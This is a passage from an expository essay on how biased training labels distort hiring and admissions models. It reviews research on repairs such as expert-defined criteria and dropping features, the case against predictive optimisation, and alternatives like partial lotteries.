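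Erratic screening doesn't remove the interviewers' prejudice from the outcome. If the interviewers in this example unfairly passed only 25 per cent of non-traditional applicants, the model would score traditional ones higher even if the screener had chosen applicants at random. Whether a company should train on past offers therefore depends on how fair its interviewers are, which it can't learn from the offers.

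A label from outside the company avoids part of this problem. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, followed applicants' later success in the labour market and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. Later success still depends on other employers, who may share the recruiters' prejudices. In field experiments by the economist Mallory Avery and colleagues, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators also saw the applicants' AI scores. Closing the gap doesn't necessarily make the ratings accurate.

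### What each repair assumes

The most direct repair is to collect a better label, as the maker of the health program did when it combined cost with measures of health. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a data-entry company, which could measure its staff by their hours at work or by how much data they enter. Women may work fewer hours because of duties at home, so the amount entered is probably the better choice. This repair requires a better measure that the organisation can afford. For a manager or a nurse, the better measure may not be obvious.

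An organisation can also predict several outcomes and combine them, which helps most when the labels have different faults. Suppose two groups are equally good at a job, but for the second group, ratings are 0.4 points too low and sales figures, on the same scale, are 0.2 points too high. The average of the two is only 0.1 points too low. If the sales figures were instead 0.2 points too low, perhaps because managers gave the second group worse customers, the average would be 0.3 points too low, which is better than the ratings but worse than the sales figures alone. Someone must also choose the weights, as in the call centre.

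An easier step is to change the target and see which results hold. Li and colleagues did this by training their models to predict who would get an offer, whether or not the person accepted it. Both models still did better than the recruiters. The ordinary model now chose a group that was less than 2 per cent Black or Hispanic, and the exploring model chose one that was about 15 per cent. The ordinary model still reduced diversity and the exploring model still increased it, but the size of the increase changed a lot. The check assumes that the targets don't share a bias. The company's interviewers influenced both targets, so agreement between them is weak evidence about whether the interviewers were fair.

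Other methods correct the labels mathematically, by giving some past cases more weight or by allowing for a different error rate in each group. These methods need an assumption about how the errors arose. In the earlier example of a rater who marked down able people, the second group had 30 "good" labels among 100 people. If the rater recognised every able person, 30 were able. If the rater missed a quarter of them, 40 were able (30/0.75), and if the rater missed two-fifths, 50 were (30/0.6). The labels are the same in all three cases, so the size of the correction has to come from outside the labels.

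### Why leaving out a feature can help

More information normally makes predictions more accurate, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed in 2024 that it may not when the label is biased. Isley and colleagues use this result to explain their own findings.

Suppose a man and a woman have the same grades and both deserve a score of 14, but a biased assessor gives the man 14 and the woman 12. A model that uses only grades predicts the average, 13, for both, but it can predict 14 and 12 if it also uses a feature that reveals their sex.

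| Features | Average squared error against the labels | Average squared error against the deserved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 1 | 1 |
| Grades and a feature revealing sex | 0 | 2 |

The extra feature makes the model look perfect while doubling its real error. Without it, the model is off by one point on both scores but ranks the two people correctly.

Dropping a feature helps when it adds little information about the true quality beyond what the other features provide, but can do harm when it adds more. For example, if Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's" because the CV data left out relevant experience, removing more information would not have helped. An organisation that could measure the true quality would know which features to drop, but it would then hardly need the biased label. Zanger-Tishler and co-authors gave no method for choosing the features without measuring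 the true quality.

### Replacing the text with expert criteria

Isley and colleagues propose asking experts which facts matter and letting the model see only those. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 admissions round. Each application included a CV, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20.

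The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added a bias of known size. They raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and checked the results against the originals.

Most of the models received the text as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The inputs did not include the applicants' sex, but given the embeddings for one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, a model could identify which was which 99.6 per cent of the time.

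To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. They then calculated how many points higher a model scored the male version on average. If the error in the labels depends only on a person's sex, a model that predicts the altered labels as well as its inputs allow will have a bias of

B = B₀ + 2b × d

B₀ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores, and 2b is the average gap between men and women that the researchers added. The last term, d, is how much the probability that the applicant is a man, judged from the inputs, rises when the application changes from its female version to its male version. The model inherits none of the added bias if the inputs reveal nothing about sex (d = 0), and all of it if they reveal sex completely (d = 1).

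For the embeddings, d was 0.91 and B₀ was −0.64, so at b = 1 the formula gives a bias of about 1.2 points in favour of men (−0.64 + 2 × 0.91). The measured bias broadly followed the formula. When the researchers admitted the 20 per cent of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women fell to almost nothing at b = 2.5, and the average original score of those admitted fell too.

The negative B₀ means that a model trained on the original scores favoured women, but it doesn't show that the officers did. When the researchers accounted for a fuller set of facts about the applicants, they found no significant difference between men's and women's scores. The embeddings had probably missed some of those facts, and the model used sex as a proxy for them.

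The researchers also tried three standard repairs:

- Removing names, pronouns and other clues from the text before making the embeddings. A model could still tell men from women 81.3 per cent of the time.
- Making every number in the embeddings uncorrelated with sex. This pushed the model towards admitting men and women at equal rates, even if one group had stronger applications, and it selected people with lower original scores than the expert criteria did.
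- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions. This removed the measured bias, including the −0.64 that didn't come from unfair scores, so it penalised women.

For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 criteria. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in particular courses), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. A language model read each application and filled in the values. These criteria revealed much less about applicants' sex. A model using them predicted it correctly only 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

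The model trained on the criteria had almost no measured bias at any value of b. The classes it admitted also had the highest original scores and the most even balance of men and women. A model given both the criteria and the embeddings predicted the altered scores better and the original scores worse, as in the example with the two applicants who deserved a 14.

The test favoured the method in two ways. The added bias depended only on sex, which the criteria left out. The criteria also came from the officers' own scoring guide, so they were bound to recover the officers' scores well. If the officers undervalue some kinds of work experience, the test still treats their scores as correct. A second test therefore used first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who had enrolled in 2024. The criteria again selected better students than the embeddings did. This evidence is more independent,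 but it covers only people the programme had admitted.

The method did badly when the bias favoured a criterion on the list. The researchers added points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men had taken, and took points from everyone else. The model still scored male and female versions of an application alike, but it learned to overvalue those degrees. As the added bias grew, the people it admitted had lower original scores than those chosen by the models with embeddings. Expert criteria can keep a model from reacting to an applicant's sex, but they don't correct the weights it learns for legitimate qualifications from a biased label.

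### The case for giving up the prediction

Even a perfect label wouldn't satisfy Wang and colleagues. They argue that predictive optimisation, their term for basing decisions about people on machine predictions of their future, is presumptively illegitimate. From 387 reports, papers and web pages they collected 47 examples of such systems, and they studied eight in detail:

| System | What it predicts or scores |
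|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of crime or failure to appear before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Mistreatment of children |
| HireVue | Job performance |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness |
| Facebook's system | Suicide |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk |

"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections, and the mismatch between the label and the quality it stands for is only one. Another is that people in the training data often differ from the people the system later judges. Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Errors can fall more heavily on some groups. People can change their behaviour to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. Proper appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves.

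The remaining objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A lender that perfectly predicted default at 25 per cent interest would refuse the borrower with $350 a month to spare, who could have repaid at 10 per cent. A company that hires whoever will sell the most may end up with staff who are rude to customers and unhelpful to each other, and sell less overall.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, but the evidence is only partial or circumstantial for four of the seven objections to HireVue and six of the seven to Upstart. They attribute much of this weakness to companies' secrecy. That is plausible, but the argument against the hiring and credit systems still rests less on measured failures than the argument against COMPAS does.

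Wang and colleagues don't propose a ban, but they want a system's developers to show that it does no harm, by answering 27 questions about the seven objections, and to drop the project if they can't. At present, critics have to show that a system does harm. US law puts a similar burden on employers, but only after someone has shown that a test harms a protected group. Wang and colleagues would demand less from a private company than from a government, and less where people have a choice. Unlike a defendant in court, a rejected job applicant can try elsewhere, though this helps less if many employers buy from the same vendor. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that 60 per cent of the 100 largest US companies used HireVue.

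### What would replace it?

Kleinberg and colleagues had already asked in 2019 how employers would decide whom to hire if they stopped predicting. A recruiter who picks someone for an interview is also predicting, and Kleinberg and colleagues think recruiters usually do so less accurately than a model and with more room for bias. Cowgill argues that removing all bias from a model trained on ordinary company records is nearly impossible, but that such a model may still be less biased than the people it replaces.

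This reply is a strong argument against the claim that employers should never use such models. Both field studies found that models chose better than recruiters by the available measures, and the better-designed study found this for productivity too. But developers still need to justify each particular system. In Cowgill's own theory, the same method makes hiring worse if the screeners were consistently biased, and an employer can't tell whether its screeners were biased in this way without checking. Wang and colleagues mostly test systems against what their developers claim, and a system can fall short of those claims but still choose better than a recruiter who has only six seconds. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

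One alternative they suggest is to keep a model but make it simple enough for people to check and challenge. Another is to decide by published categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States gave priority to groups such as health workers rather than ranking people by their predicted risk of death. It chose these groups partly because of their risk and partly because people felt they deserved priority. Everyone could understand the order and argue about it. An employer could similarly hire everyone with a certain licence and two years' experience, although more people would often qualify than it needed.

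An employer that gives up the prediction could use a partial lottery, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has the same chance. If 100 qualified people apply for 10 jobs, each has a one in ten chance, and the employer doesn't have to claim that the tenth applicant is better than the eleventh. It would also learn how a random sample of qualified people perform, which would remove much of the problem of selective labels. But it would still have to define "qualified", and that definition can be as biased as any other label.

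Wang and colleagues propose such lotteries but don't test them on hiring or lending. Li and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence. Strict recruiters chose no better than lenient ones, so a draw among borderline applicants might have done about as well as the extra strictness. But applicants chosen by the models were about three times as likely to be hired as those chosen by the recruiters, so a draw among all qualified applicants would probably throw away useful information, at least when success is measured by hiring. A draw among people with nearly equal scores would lose much less. For lenders, how much information a draw would lose depends on how well the minimum standard already predicts who will repay.

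Even less evidence exists about what happens when the people a model scores help design it. Isley and colleagues' criteria improved over several rounds of discussion, in which officers pointed out facts the model had left out, but the officers were the decision-makers, and applicants had no part in the process. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would probably live after a transplant. It failed partly because the predictions weren't accurate enough, and partly because the target would have favored patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger, which gave people a reason to neglect their health.
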